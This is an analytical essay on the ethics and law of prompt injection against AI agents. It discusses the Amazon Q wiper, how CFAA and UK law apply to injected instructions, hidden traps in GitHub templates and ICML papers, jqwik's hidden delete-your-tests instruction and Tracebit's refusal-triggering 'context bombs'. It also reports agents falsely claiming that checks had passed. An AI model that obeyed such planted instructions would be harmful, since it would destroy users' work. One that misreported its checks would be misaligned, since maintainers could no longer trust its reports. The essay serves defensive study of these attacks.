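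A harmless sentence would also have tested Amazon's honesty. A stolen token that can alter a widely used product deserves a public notice whatever the thief writes with it, so silence would still have been damning. A harmless message can draw press coverage too, as Zenity's campaign on Moltbook did with nothing worse than a link. A defender of the attack might answer that a company could reasonably decide not to alarm customers about a harmless sentence, and that is partly right. But if the test only worked when Amazon had something dangerous to hide, it depended on putting something dangerous on customers' machines.

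The person also could not have been certain that the text would fail everywhere. They had built a working route into the extension and were relying on one mistake to make the last step harmless. The planted code ran its command through each machine's own shell, which differs between Windows and other systems, and the person could hardly have tested every combination in use. A developer adapting the extension might also have fixed the mistake without understanding what the code was for, or another intruder might have fixed it on purpose. The Stack reported that several attackers apparently knew of the CodeBuild weakness.

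The risk fell on people who had nothing to do with Amazon's security. Suppose one of the volunteers who maintain Ines's booking software had installed 1.84.0 on a computer that could reach the cloud account holding the shop's bookings. If the person who planted the wiper had misjudged the error that made it fail, Ines could have lost her bookings because a stranger wanted to embarrass a company she may never have dealt with. Even though the wiper failed, the volunteer would still have had to find out which version he had, remove it and decide whether to believe Amazon's assurances.

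The person did not act quickly to end the danger, which weakens the argument that these users were already at risk because anyone could have stolen the same token. By their own account they had access from about the end of June, but they planted the code two weeks later and let Amazon release it. Their published remarks mention no earlier attempt to warn the company.

Motive affects what people do with their access, so Quinn goes a little too far in considering it irrelevant when somebody can delete a customer's cloud resources. If the person's account is true, they deserve less blame than a real attacker, who would have used the same token to steal passwords or destroy files. But good intentions did not make the code safer for the people who installed it.

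### The least effect that proves the point

The case supports the rule that anyone sending an instruction to someone else's agent should choose the smallest effect that would prove the point, affect as few people as possible, and stop once the point is proved. They should judge the effect by what would happen if their safeguards failed. By that standard, a wiper with a deliberate error counts as destructive, so a safer choice is a nonsense word, which is harmless even if every agent obeys the instruction. These limits apply even when the sender has permission, and following them doesn't replace permission.

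Wiz came much closer to meeting this standard. It used a pull request to obtain a token with control over the repository, and could have added code to a library that it estimates is in 66 per cent of cloud environments, but it stopped and reported the problem. But it went further than it needed to. Its researchers used the token to make their own account an administrator, although they had already confirmed that the token's owner had that power. They also requested 200 new apps at once from GitHub, a company they were not testing, to obtain an account number that would get past Amazon's filter. Wiz does not say whether it had permission for any of this.

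The person could have begun without touching Amazon's repository. Anyone can rent AWS CodeBuild, so they could have set up their own project with a worthless token in it and shown that a stranger's pull request could extract the token. They could then have told AWS that the Amazon Q repository appeared to have the same weakness, and AWS could have checked its own token's permissions in minutes.

If AWS had disputed the report, the next step would have been to ask permission to make one visible change. The person could then have added a text file containing an agreed nonsense word to a branch of the repository that Amazon never builds releases from. The file would have shown that an outsider could write to the repository, and no customer would have received it.

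Showing that Amazon would ship a stranger's change without noticing requires more, because the change has to reach a release. A tester could have put the nonsense word in a source code comment, which the computer ignores, so that the extension worked as before. But Amazon would still have had to treat that release as compromised until it knew who had altered it and what else they had done, so such a test should have Amazon's consent. Amazon could have arranged one with a few senior staff without telling the people who review changes.

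None of this would have stopped the person from embarrassing Amazon. They could have told AWS when they would publish, and then told 404 Media that a stranger had been able to rewrite a coding assistant with more than 900,000 installations. If Amazon had said nothing to its customers before that date, the dated report would have been better evidence of that than the wiper was.

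## What anti-hacking law says about injected instructions

The person who planted the wiper in Amazon Q used a stolen access token, which is hacking by almost any definition. Tom's comment on the brake-pad forum is much harder to classify. He didn't steal a token or connect to any of Ines's computers, but his comment could make her agent send an email. American courts would have to apply a 1984 statute to what he did, and they do not appear to have ruled on a similar case.

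### The two main offences

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000.

The best-known offence in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Congress never defined "without authorization", and Kerr's *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) lists seven federal cases in which guilt or innocence depended on a dispute about authorisation.

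The other offence does not require access. A person commits it by knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Deleting files and slowing a service down both count, but courts generally hold that leaking a secret does not. Two related offences cover reckless or accidental damage, but only if the person first intentionally gained access without authorisation.

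The Supreme Court narrowed the access offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had used his own valid login to search a police database for a man who was paying him. The court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database and his corrupt purpose made no difference (American Constitution Society, *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*). Under this "gates-up-or-down" test, a person commits the offence by entering an area of a computer that is off limits to them, but not by misusing what is in an area they may enter.

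This protects researchers who break a website's terms of use while viewing pages open to them, though perhaps not completely. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that the court did not say that only technical barriers such as passwords count as gates. The CFAA also has no exemption for research.

### Three versions of Tom's instruction

Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024), in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, give the fullest analysis of how these rules apply to prompt injection. They distinguish direct injections, which an attacker types into a model, from indirect ones, which reach the model through a web page, an email or a file. They also separate injections that only extract information from those that damage or repurpose a system. They think the case for liability is strongest when someone with no right to use a model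 extracts information from it directly. Liability is more doubtful for indirect injections, which include all of Tom's.

Suppose Tom puts his request for a greeting on his own website, and Ines's agent visits while looking for brake pads. Tom has not accessed the shop's computer in any ordinary sense, because the agent came to his site. Albert and colleagues likewise point out that in indirect injections generally, an innocent user does the accessing without meaning to. The greeting also damages nothing, so Tom has very probably not broken the CFAA.

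The answer is less certain if the page tells visiting agents to delete files, as some of the pages in Google's search did. An agent that obeys causes damage, and the author plainly wanted it to. The author could still argue that he transmitted nothing, because the visitor's own software fetched the text. Albert and colleagues think this is a reason to limit liability, although they also cite a ruling that a company knowingly caused a transmission by placing a cookie on a customer's computer. It would be odd if someone who wrote a destructive command for agents could escape liability because an agent fetched it.

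If Tom emails the greeting request to Ines's shop, he has chosen his recipient and knowingly sent the text. But the shop publishes its address so that strangers can write to it. In *Pulte Homes*, a case about a trade union that flooded a housebuilder with calls and emails, a federal appeals court dismissed the claims that depended on unauthorised access, because the builder had not adequately alleged that the union lacked permission to email it. The damage claim survived because the flood had stopped the company from using its systems properly. One short greeting would not do that, but an instruction might if it made the agent send thousands of emails, or if it stayed in the agent's memory and changed how it treated Ines's customers from then on.

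Now suppose Tom's email asks the agent for the shop's customer list, and the agent sends it. He intended to obtain the information and did. Albert and colleagues show that the wording of *Van Buren* supports two readings of this case. In some passages, the wrong is entering a closed part of the computer. On that reading Tom was dishonest but didn't break in, like a thief who talks through a shut front door and persuades someone inside to read him a letter. Under other passages, it is enough that a person obtained information from an area that was off limits, as the customer list certainly was.

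They developed these readings for people attacking a chatbot with which they already have an account. Tom has no account with Ines's agent, which may make his position worse, unless a public email address counts as permission to write to whatever reads the mail.

The law is much clearer in extreme cases. If the agent sends Tom a password and he logs in with it, he has accessed the system without authorization, and his good intentions are no defence. If he tests only his own agent on his own computer, he has not violated the CFAA.

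The offences also leave a gap for carelessness. Suppose the greeting request confuses a badly built agent, which wipes the shop's order book. The main damage offence does not apply because Tom did not intend the damage, and the reckless damage offence requires that he gained unauthorised access. If leaving text for an agent to find is not access, Tom may not be liable even if he was reckless. By contrast, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that the reckless damage offence could apply to a company that deliberately disables a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks.

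An American defendant could also argue that an English sentence is speech, which the First Amendment protects. In 2008 Boston's transit authority tried to stop MIT students from giving a conference talk on how to ride the subway free, claiming that the talk would transmit damaging information. At a hearing, the judge doubted that Congress had meant the law to be so broad, but the case settled without an opinion. Albert and colleagues think that a damage claim over a plain-English prompt might well fail on constitutional grounds. But they acknowledge that courts give less protection to words that the recipient is supposed to follow mechanically, which seems a serious problem for Tom because he wrote his sentence for machines to obey.

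### Too much law or too little

Albert and colleagues fear that the CFAA may catch honest researchers, whereas Thej Khanna, a Cornell undergraduate, fears that criminals who use prompt injection will escape it. In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article for the Cornell Policy Review, he argues that the person who plants the text never passes through an access control, while the agent passes through each one with valid credentials and has no guilty mind. An attack can therefore succeed without anyone exceeding their authorised access.

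Albert and colleagues, like Khanna, doubt that someone who plants an indirect injection accesses or transmits anything. They can imagine a court treating the innocent user as a conduit for an attacker who poisons a model's training data, though they call the theory novel. Khanna reads *Van Buren* strictly and finds no alternative theory that satisfies it.

Injected instructions can be compared to SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form that expects, say, a name, and the website's database carries it out. Kerr considers this unauthorised and illegal, and both articles cite him. The comparison works fairly well for an email that extracts Ines's customer list, because Tom sends the command to her system himself. It works badly for text on his own website, which he sends to nobody in particular. Khanna's gap is therefore widest for text left for any agent to find,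 and narrower for a message aimed at one operator.

The proposed remedies also differ, since one would narrow liability and the other would widen it. Albert and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith researchers, through company promises and preferably through changes to the statute. Khanna would extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases where someone compels an authorised system to act outside its user's objectives. That would cover the thief's conduct, but it could also make Tom's greeting a federal offence, since sending it was not among Ines's or Paul's objectives. Any such change would need an exemption for research, or at least a requirement of real harm.

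Khanna also proposes that those who deploy agents should have a duty to take reasonable precautions against injection. He points to the clothing company Guess, which settled with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2003 after failing to protect customers against SQL injection. Such a duty is sensible for companies that build agents or run them for thousands of customers. It would be harsh on Ines, because she cannot inspect the product she bought and the vendor is better placed to add the precautions.

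### What the courts have decided since

The lawsuits that come closest to the subject involve direct injections by business rivals. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI medical search service, sued Pathway Medical in February 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence accused Pathway of impersonating a Florida medical provider and then carrying out dozens of injections to discover how the service worked. Pathway Medical (2025) replied that the CFAA does not apply to public websites. OpenEvidence brought similar claims against Doximity and Veracity Health, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that the Veracity case settled.

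Judge Richard Stearns allowed OpenEvidence's computer-fraud claims against Doximity to go forward, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access* reports. The ruling lets OpenEvidence try to prove its case, but it does not establish that prompt injection is hacking. The facts are also quite different from Tom's. OpenEvidence alleges that Doximity's engineers posed as doctors to use a service meant for doctors, so it can argue that they lacked authorization before anyone typed an injection.

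A ruling from August 2026 may matter more, although it did not involve injection. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon's website at customers' request, and a district judge had granted an injunction. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction. Ballard Spahr quotes the court's reasoning that the agent is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" and that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. EFF, the digital-rights group, had argued for this result and thinks it is legally and technically correct.

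Both sides could use this reasoning in a case about injection. Tom could say that Ines's agent is her tool, so she accessed her own mailbox and he accessed nothing. Ines could reply that Tom was the one using the tool when it opened her customer list, because he was directing it. Her reply seems stronger if Tom asked for the list, just as a burglar who uses the householder's ladder has still climbed in himself. But Perplexity's customers wanted the agent to do what it did, so the court did not need to decide who is using a tool that a stranger has taken over. The ruling was also preliminary, and the court noted limits to its holding, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026).

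### The Justice Department's promise to researchers

Since May 2022, US Department of Justice policy has been that federal prosecutors should decline to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or service, or the people who use it, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify.

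The definition does not require the owner's permission, so it is easier for Tom to meet than the strictest ethical standards. His purpose qualifies, but whether his method was designed to avoid harm depends on details such as how mild the greeting was and how ready he is to take the comment down. If he keeps the results for a conference talk and never tells Ines, it will be harder for him to claim that he used them primarily to make people safer.

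Zenity's campaign on Moltbook probably meets the definition too, if the CFAA applies to it. Its effect on the agents was mild, and its findings were useful to the public. A prosecutor might question whether research that also advertises a product is "solely" for testing, but much ordinary security research would fail that strict reading. A better objection is that Zenity had no plan for the copies that other agents made, which bears on whether it designed the campaign to avoid harm. The probe that somebody left online in OpenAI's Codex repository has a weaker case for meeting the definition.

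All of this applies only to federal prosecutors. Albert and colleagues stress that the policy is discretionary and that the department could change it at any time. It does not bind the states, which have their own computer-crime laws, or stop companies from suing. Companies can take a broad view of hacking. In 2024 OpenAI told a court that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT by using deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use.

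The $5,000 loss threshold gives Tom some protection from Ines, whose loss might be only an afternoon spent changing her agent's settings. A hospital that called in outside investigators could exceed it within a day. *Shooting the Messenger* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) examines a dispute over whether the cost of repairing a flaw counts as a loss when a researcher has merely revealed it. The answer matters to anyone reporting a weakness in an agent, since repairs can be expensive. A vendor's safe harbour can remove the risk of a suit by that vendor, but it doesn't bind Ines or the hospital, who never signed one.

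### Britain and Portugal

British law fits injected instructions more closely. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if he knows the access is unauthorised. He need not have a particular computer in mind. A British prosecutor would not have to show that Tom entered the shop's system himself, or that he had ever heard of the shop. Tom could still argue that an operator who lets an agent read public forums and send email has accepted that it may answer a stranger's harmless request, but that argument would not help him if he had asked for the customer list.

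Britain's Computer Misuse Act also covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, including acts that someone causes to happen, even if the person was only reckless about the impairment. A careless sender whose request for a greeting leads an agent to wipe an order book may therefore face more legal risk in Britain than in the United States, if he knew he had no authority to direct the agent.

The 1990 Act contained no specific defence for researchers. In late 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that the government intended to amend it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* reports the announcement under the heading of a statutory defence for ethical hackers. Researchers can rely on such a defence in court only once Parliament has enacted it and it is in force.

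Portugal has gone further by amending its cybercrime law to protect people who find vulnerabilities in good faith. The government published the amendment, Decree-Law 125/2025, on 4 December 2025, and the new rules took effect on 3 April 2026, according to PTSOC (2026), a Portuguese cybersecurity publication. They cover acts that would otherwise be unlawful access or interception, under strict conditions. Researchers must report the weakness immediately, including to the national cybersecurity centre, as Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* explains, and must delete any data within ten days of the repair. They may do only what is needed to find the flaw, and may not disrupt services, alter data or profit beyond their normal professional pay.

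These conditions are easier to meet for a researcher who studies one identifiable system than for one who probes strangers' agents. Tom has to report to the system's owner, which he cannot do if an agent follows his instruction without revealing whose it is. He could report to the national centre, but it would not know whom to warn either.

The Portuguese exemption also excludes phishing and social engineering, terms that lawmakers wrote with human victims in mind. If a Portuguese researcher persuaded agents with appealing stories, as Zenity did on Moltbook, a court would have to decide whether persuading a machine counts as social engineering. Under a literal reading, it would not, but such posts can also mislead the agents' operators.

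### Lawful and wrong, unlawful and right

A researcher who asks only whether an injection is legal can therefore get a favourable answer for the wrong reason. The CFAA may not cover Tom's comment on a public forum because he accessed no computer, but that conclusion rests on the meaning of "access" and has little to do with how he treated Ines. Her agent still acted for a stranger in her name, and she still has to find out why. The careless sender is a starker example, because he may have committed no federal offence even though he destroyed a small business's records for an experiment he could have run at home.

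A message can also be legally riskier than another but ethically better. Suppose Tom receives a greeting from an anonymous address, and only the agent ever answers his replies. He could write once more and instruct the agent to show its operator a warning that it obeys strangers. This message may be legally riskier than his original comment, particularly in Britain, because he now knows that the agent is vulnerable and that nobody has allowed him to direct it. But it is ethically much better, because it uses the weakness once, to tell the one person who can fix it, when he has no other way to reach them.

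Albert and Grimmelmann (2023) go further in *Do the Right Thing*, arguing that computing professionals may sometimes need to break a law because breaking it is right. The danger is that researchers will judge their own cases too generously, as the person behind the Amazon Q wiper may have done. Tom can guard against this, and stay close to *The Menlo Report*'s principle of respect for law, by getting legal advice before he sends the warning, signing it, and keeping a copy of everything he sends.

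## Hidden instructions that expose AI-written contributions and reviews

Tom's comment tests whether agents will obey a stranger. Some software maintainers and conference organisers assume many will, and use hidden instructions to detect pull requests and reviews written by agents. The instruction is usually mild, such as adding a symbol to a title. Maintainers and organisers also have a better claim to instruct these agents than Tom or Zenity had, because the agents came to them and they set the rules for their own projects and conferences. But people have used the same technique to get favourable reviews, and one maintainer used it to tell visitors' agents to delete files.

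### What projects tell contributors' agents

Many open-source projects have a template that GitHub copies into each new pull request for the contributor to fill in. Some projects hide notes to the contributor's agent in this template. In their census of hidden text on GitHub, Nakibly and Babo classed 345 items as defensive, meaning that the text was intended to restrict visiting agents, make them identify themselves or trap them. Of these, 309 were in pull requests.

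Nakibly and Babo sorted the 313 defensive items from their four-month crawl by type. In 56 per cent, the project told agents not to fill in the part of the form meant for a human. The OpenHands projects, for example, reserve a section where a person has to vouch for the testing. About 32 per cent asked agents to identify themselves. The Fleet project asks for the names of the tool and the model, and the agent supplied them in the pull request that the researchers examined. Only 4 per cent, or about a dozen items, were traps. In one, the opency project promised "a special process" to any automated agent that added three robot emojis to the title of its submission.

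Three projects, OpenHands, PostHog and Vexa, wrote 69 per cent of the defensive items in the crawl, so the percentages mostly reflect their policies. A census of hidden text also can't show how many projects openly ask about AI use.

Asking an agent to leave a section blank or name the model used needs little defence, because a project can decide what it accepts and an empty box doesn't harm the agent's user. Hiding these requests mostly keeps the form tidy, since people filling it in don't need to read instructions meant for machines.

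### A promise of faster treatment

The maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of connectors between language models and outside tools, described a similar trap in Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026). The maintainer had reviewed and closed over 2,000 pull requests by hand in a year. Then pull requests rose from a handful a day to 20, 50 or more. Many had oddly mechanical descriptions, and some agents falsely claimed that checks had passed.

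Somebody on the project's Discord server jokingly suggested prompt injection. The maintainer added a note to the contributing guide telling automated agents that their pull requests would be fast-tracked if they put three robot emojis at the end of the title. In the next 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emojis. The maintainer thought another eight came from agents that had ignored the note, which would bring the share written by agents to roughly 70 per cent.

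The 21 are good evidence that agents were reading the guide, though an impatient human might have added the emojis to get a faster decision. The other eight are a guess based on experience.

The maintainer doesn't suggest that the note was hidden, so the trap worked in a file that anyone could read. The problem is the note's false promise of a fast track. The maintainer uses the absence of emojis to give priority to people, so an agent that accepts the offer moves its operator's contribution down the queue. Suppose Ines's agent writes a fix for the shop's booking software, and she sees in its records that it asked for the fast track. She would wait for a quick answer that the project never meant to give.

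The maintainer would have treated her better with an honest note saying that the project sorts machine-written contributions separately and asking agents to mark theirs. Fewer agents might have complied without the bribe, but Fleet's request offered no reward and the agent still named its model. The maintainer later asked contributors directly how they had set up their agents, and several replied.

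The maintainer also wondered whether identified bots could be made to do extra work that would make their contributions valuable. This is reasonable if the work is a condition of entry. The list already requires validation checks, and at least one bot had signed up for an account and configured a build to pass them. Using a contributor's agent for something unrelated to its contribution would be wrong, because the operator pays for the computing. Nakibly and Babo counted it as an attack when one account filed issues that required any agent working on them to "star", or endorse, all of the account's repositories.

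### jqwik: telling agents to delete a user's tests

Johannes Link, the developer of the Java testing library jqwik, went much further. On 25 May 2026 he released version 1.10.0, which printed a line during test runs instructing agents to delete the jqwik tests and code. *Protestware for coding agents* (2026) explains that jqwik then sent control codes that erased the line from an interactive terminal. A developer watching the screen would not see the instruction, but an agent that captured the output would receive all of it. Agents read this kind of output when asked to fix a failing build.

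A user found the line two days later while checking an automatic update. The release notes had strongly discouraged using jqwik with coding agents, but a reader commenting on OSnews' *Open source project contains hidden instruction for “AI” agents* complained that the notes did not disclose the instruction. Link added a description after the criticism began. He considers generative AI unethical and called the line "openly communicated resistance".

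Even people who sympathised with Link's aim objected to his method. Хакер's *Разработчик внедрил в свой код вредоносный промпт для борьбы с ИИ* (2026), a Russian report, covers the response of Ramon Batllet, a Java developer who was among the first to raise the problem. Batllet objected to a command that was as destructive as possible and came with no warning, limits or opt-out, but not to protecting a project from agents. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, could understand maintainers wanting to nudge their users, but thought Link had gone too far by hiding the message and targeting tests that users had written themselves. Link told Ars Technica that he had received threats and would not comment further without consulting a lawyer.

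It is unclear whether the instruction destroyed anything. Batllet reported that Claude Code had recognised and ignored it. Playtech's *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul*, relaying a story in The Register, claims that several agents deleted important files, but names no affected project. Playtech also reports that a later version of jqwik only tells agents not to use the library. Link could have started with that message, which states his objection without endangering anyone's work.

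OSnews defended Link, arguing that people who let an AI tool add someone else's code to their work without knowing what it does have only themselves to blame. The argument has some merit, since Link committed the change openly, under a method name that mentioned coding agents, and anyone who read the source could have found it. But hardly anybody reads every line of a minor update to a testing tool, and the colleague who wrote the tests may not have chosen the agent. The documentation describes erasing the line as a courtesy to human readers, but doing so also removed the warning that a developer was most likely to notice.

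Earlier protests by software maintainers were easier to classify. In 2022, according to *Protestware for coding agents*, the node-ipc package overwrote files on machines with Russian and Belarusian addresses, while other packages printed anti-war banners. Jqwik also only printed text, but unlike the banners, its text was meant for coding agents rather than people. Security scanners look for suspicious network connections or changes to files, so they would not normally flag a program that prints a sentence.

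Unlike the person who altered Amazon Q, Link had every right to publish a new version of his own software, but he had no right to have agents delete his users' tests. The instruction only affected users whose agents were badly built, so it is a weak defence to say that a well-built agent would ignore it. A robot emoji shows a maintainer that a contributor used an agent and does the contributor little other harm, whereas deleting the tests could destroy days of work unless the user had kept a copy.

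### Authors who asked for praise

Academic reviewers also use AI where it is unwelcome, and authors soon exploited this. The blog post *Prompt injection in peer review* recounts that in 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and other outlets found dozens of preprints containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. It adds that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) forbids such injections and may reject the paper or all its authors' submissions.

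The authors had a partial excuse, because a reviewer who reads the paper never sees the hidden text. It can only influence a review by someone who has given the paper to a language model, perhaps against the rules. Philosophy News asked one author whether it would have been better to use a prompt that did not serve their own interests, such as an instruction to refuse the review. The author had not thought of this at the time, but in hindsight would have preferred it because it might not have put their paper at risk. They added that a reviewer who noticed the refusal could easily get around it.

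Targeting lazy reviewers doesn't excuse hidden text that asks for praise, because the harm falls on other people. Those deciding which papers to accept receive praise that reflects nobody's opinion, and an honest author may lose a place at the conference. The text also works on reviewers who are allowed to use a model. An author who suspects a reviewer of using AI could tell the conference instead.

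Philosophy News suggests that a hidden instruction to include something like a made-up citation might be the most ethical defence, because it would expose the reviewer covertly. This is better than demanding praise, but it puts a falsehood into the review. Whoever decides on the paper could mistake that falsehood for a real objection unless they know about the hidden instruction, and the author who added it has no proper way to tell them.

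### How ICML marked its papers

ICML used the technique itself in 2026. Its chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explained in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that the conference had two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned language models entirely, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

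The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added text to the paper's PDF that a person reading it would not directly see, instructing a language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a model and pasted its answer into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases.

Because the paper's two phrases are chosen at random, a reviewer is very unlikely to include both by accident. The chance of picking any particular pair is below one in ten billion. Even if a reviewer who has never used a model happened to write ten of the listed phrases, the chance that both of the paper's phrases were among them would be only about one in 300 million. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.0001 that the method would wrongly flag any review written under Policy A. A person also checked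 every flagged review to make sure that the reviewer had not quoted the hidden text to report it.

ICML detected language model use in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use one. It deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews were among those detected, and deleted the rest of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had been designated to review in return for a paper's submission, and ICML rejected the 497 papers that depended on them, about 2 per cent of all submissions. The other 108 had no active paper that depended on their reviewing.

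The true number of violations was probably higher. In tests before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time, but a reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the model's answer. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may catch only the most careless offenders. The trap was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

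### The same technique in different hands

The authors and ICML both hid text in papers to influence a reviewer's language model, and neither asked the reviewer first. ICML's action is still much easier to defend, mainly because a model that followed its text added two phrases to the review without changing the verdict, while the authors' text did change the verdict.

ICML was also enforcing a rule that the reviewers had accepted, and had offered them an alternative. Employers who send staff fake scam emails rely on the same kind of agreement. No rule authorized the authors to deal with a reviewer's misconduct. They took on that role themselves, and the remedy they chose was a better result for their own paper.

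The conference had an interest in the outcome, because AI-written reviews damage its reputation. But catching the offenders also embarrassed it and left it needing to replace the reviews it had deleted. Other authors benefited from more honest reviewing, whereas a successful request for praise would have disadvantaged them.

ICML then published its method, its numbers and the limits of both. It also corrected its post, which had misdescribed how the rejected papers related to the detected reviewers. This openness lets outsiders challenge the evidence. The hidden requests for praise came to light only because journalists looked for them, and they would have stopped working if the authors had announced them. Openness would not have justified a bad method, though. Link described his instruction after people found it, but it still told agents to delete his users' work.

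### What critics of the traps say

The penalties are the hardest part of ICML's scheme to defend. A doctoral student could lose a paper because a co-author had pasted a chatbot's answer into a review of somebody else's work. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that a reviewer who breaks the policy on language models may lose every submission on which they are an author. In practice, ICML rejected only the papers for which the offender was the designated reviewer. That is a reasonable limit, but it does not protect a student whose co-author was the designated reviewer for their paper. ICML did have the very strong evidence that an organiser needs before punishing people on the basis of a trap.

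Some scientists object to such traps altogether. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes a researcher named Atito, who calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that does not address the larger problems of peer review and puts too much blame on reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort and co-wrote the research behind it, replied that the method was "viable and feasible" and that researchers had overwhelmingly supported it. Atito is probably right that overworked reviewers will keep looking for shortcuts, but overwork does not excuse the reviewers ICML caught, who agreed to one rule and followed another when they could have asked for the more permissive policy.

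A trap could also catch people who use AI for good reasons, such as reviewers who have dyslexia or are writing in a second language. ICML's choice of policies protected most of them. Reviewers who used a model only to correct their own sentences would not have triggered the trap either, because the instruction was in the PDF. The trap may still catch blind reviewers, since a screen reader could read the hidden instruction aloud and they might take it for a genuine request from the organisers. Agarwal and colleagues do not discuss this case.

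Software projects need to be more careful, because contributors usually have no Policy B to choose. Someone who writes a good fix and has an agent translate the description may get the same robot emojis as a spammer. Maintainers can reduce the harm by using the mark to decide what to read first and never to reject a contribution unread. The OpenHands form is better still, because maintainers use it to ask for what they need, a person who will take responsibility for the testing.

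ICLR, another machine-learning conference, similarly holds reviewers responsible for false claims and invented references, and may reject their own papers if their reviews are very poor. It uses AI-detection software to pick out reviews that need attention, and its area chairs, the senior academics who oversee reviewing, help judge them. This is fairer to a careful reviewer who used a model, but it takes more of the chairs' time, and detection software can flag a person's own writing as a machine's. ICML avoided general-purpose detectors. Its method gives near-certain evidence that somebody used a model, but doesn't show whether the review was any good.

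### Two readers, two documents

Hidden notes also accustom people to documents containing text that only machines see. Nakibly and Babo found a pull request to a widely used Python project that opened with a plan for AI agents, labelled as invisible to human reviewers. Its author meant no harm, but Nakibly and Babo warn that friendly uses of hidden text create the trust that attackers need, and these uses are growing much faster than attacks. When they removed the hidden comments from the 43 attacks in their census, none of the five models carried out an injected action. A platform that removed all hidden comments would also delete every project's defensive notices. They therefore recommend removing only hidden text that outsiders wrote, which would stop a stranger's instruction in an issue but not one that a maintainer had planted for visitors.

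Peer review has a similar difficulty. ICML put hidden text in every submission, so hidden instructions in a paper no longer prove that its author cheated. The method also catches reviewers only if their models follow instructions in the papers they review. Model makers are trying to remove this weakness, which would make models safer for users but stop the method from working.

Maintainers can avoid most of this by asking openly. They can put their rules for agents in the contributing guide or in AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents look for. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* warns, however, that a bad AGENTS.md is worse than none. People can then see what the project asks of their agents and object. An open request won't catch a contributor who deliberately removes the mark, but neither will a hidden one once people know about it.

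A conference cannot be quite so open, because a reviewer who knew the two phrases would delete them. It could still announce in advance that every paper contains a hidden test and keep only the phrases secret. ICML caught 506 people even though its test was public for nearly the whole review period, so an announcement would probably not ruin the method. It would also give reviewers tempted to break the rule a reason to write the review themselves.

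## Text planted to make an intruding agent stop

A company can hide text in its own computer systems, much as ICML hid text in papers, to stop an AI agent that has broken in and reads it. The security company Tracebit tested this in July 2026 and called the planted text a "context bomb". The intended targets are there without permission, so their operators have much less to complain about than Ines would. But the idea came from malware, and the text can stop any agent that reads it, including authorized ones.

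### How a refusal stops an attack

Providers train their models to refuse requests on certain dangerous subjects, and many also run a separate filter on the model's inputs and outputs. An agent can trigger these safeguards just by opening a file that mentions one of those subjects, because the model or the filter may treat the text as a request and refuse it. The agent then stops partway through its task.

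Tracebit sells canaries, decoy resources such as fake passwords that alert their owner when someone reads them. The alert may not leave much time to respond. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in the company's earlier tests, the strongest models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and canaries gave the defender about eight minutes' warning. The planted text goes inside the canary so that reading it also stops the agent.

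Finding text that works during an attack was the hard part. An agent has usually taken in tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) by the time it reaches the decoy, and a string that causes a refusal on its own mostly fails among so much other material. Tracebit screened candidate strings on agents doing routine maintenance in a small simulated account. It largely avoided text about hacking, because an agent that reaches the decoy is evidently willing to hack. Text on sensitive biological subjects worked on the leading Western models, and Chinese text on politically sensitive subjects worked on Chinese models run by Chinese providers. Many strings worked better with standard injection techniques added, such as an urgent note addressed to the agent.

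### The test in a simulated company account

The main test in Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) used an AWS account with about 300 resources, made to look like a company's working environment. The researchers left in mistakes that opened ten routes of attack, from collecting passwords to making oneself an administrator. Each agent started with a low-level user's access keys. It was told to act as a red teamer (someone hired to test a system by attacking it), explore everything, and do as much as it could without destroying anything. The researchers compared runs in a clean account with runs in the same account plus a decoy secret containing the text, which the agents had not been told about.

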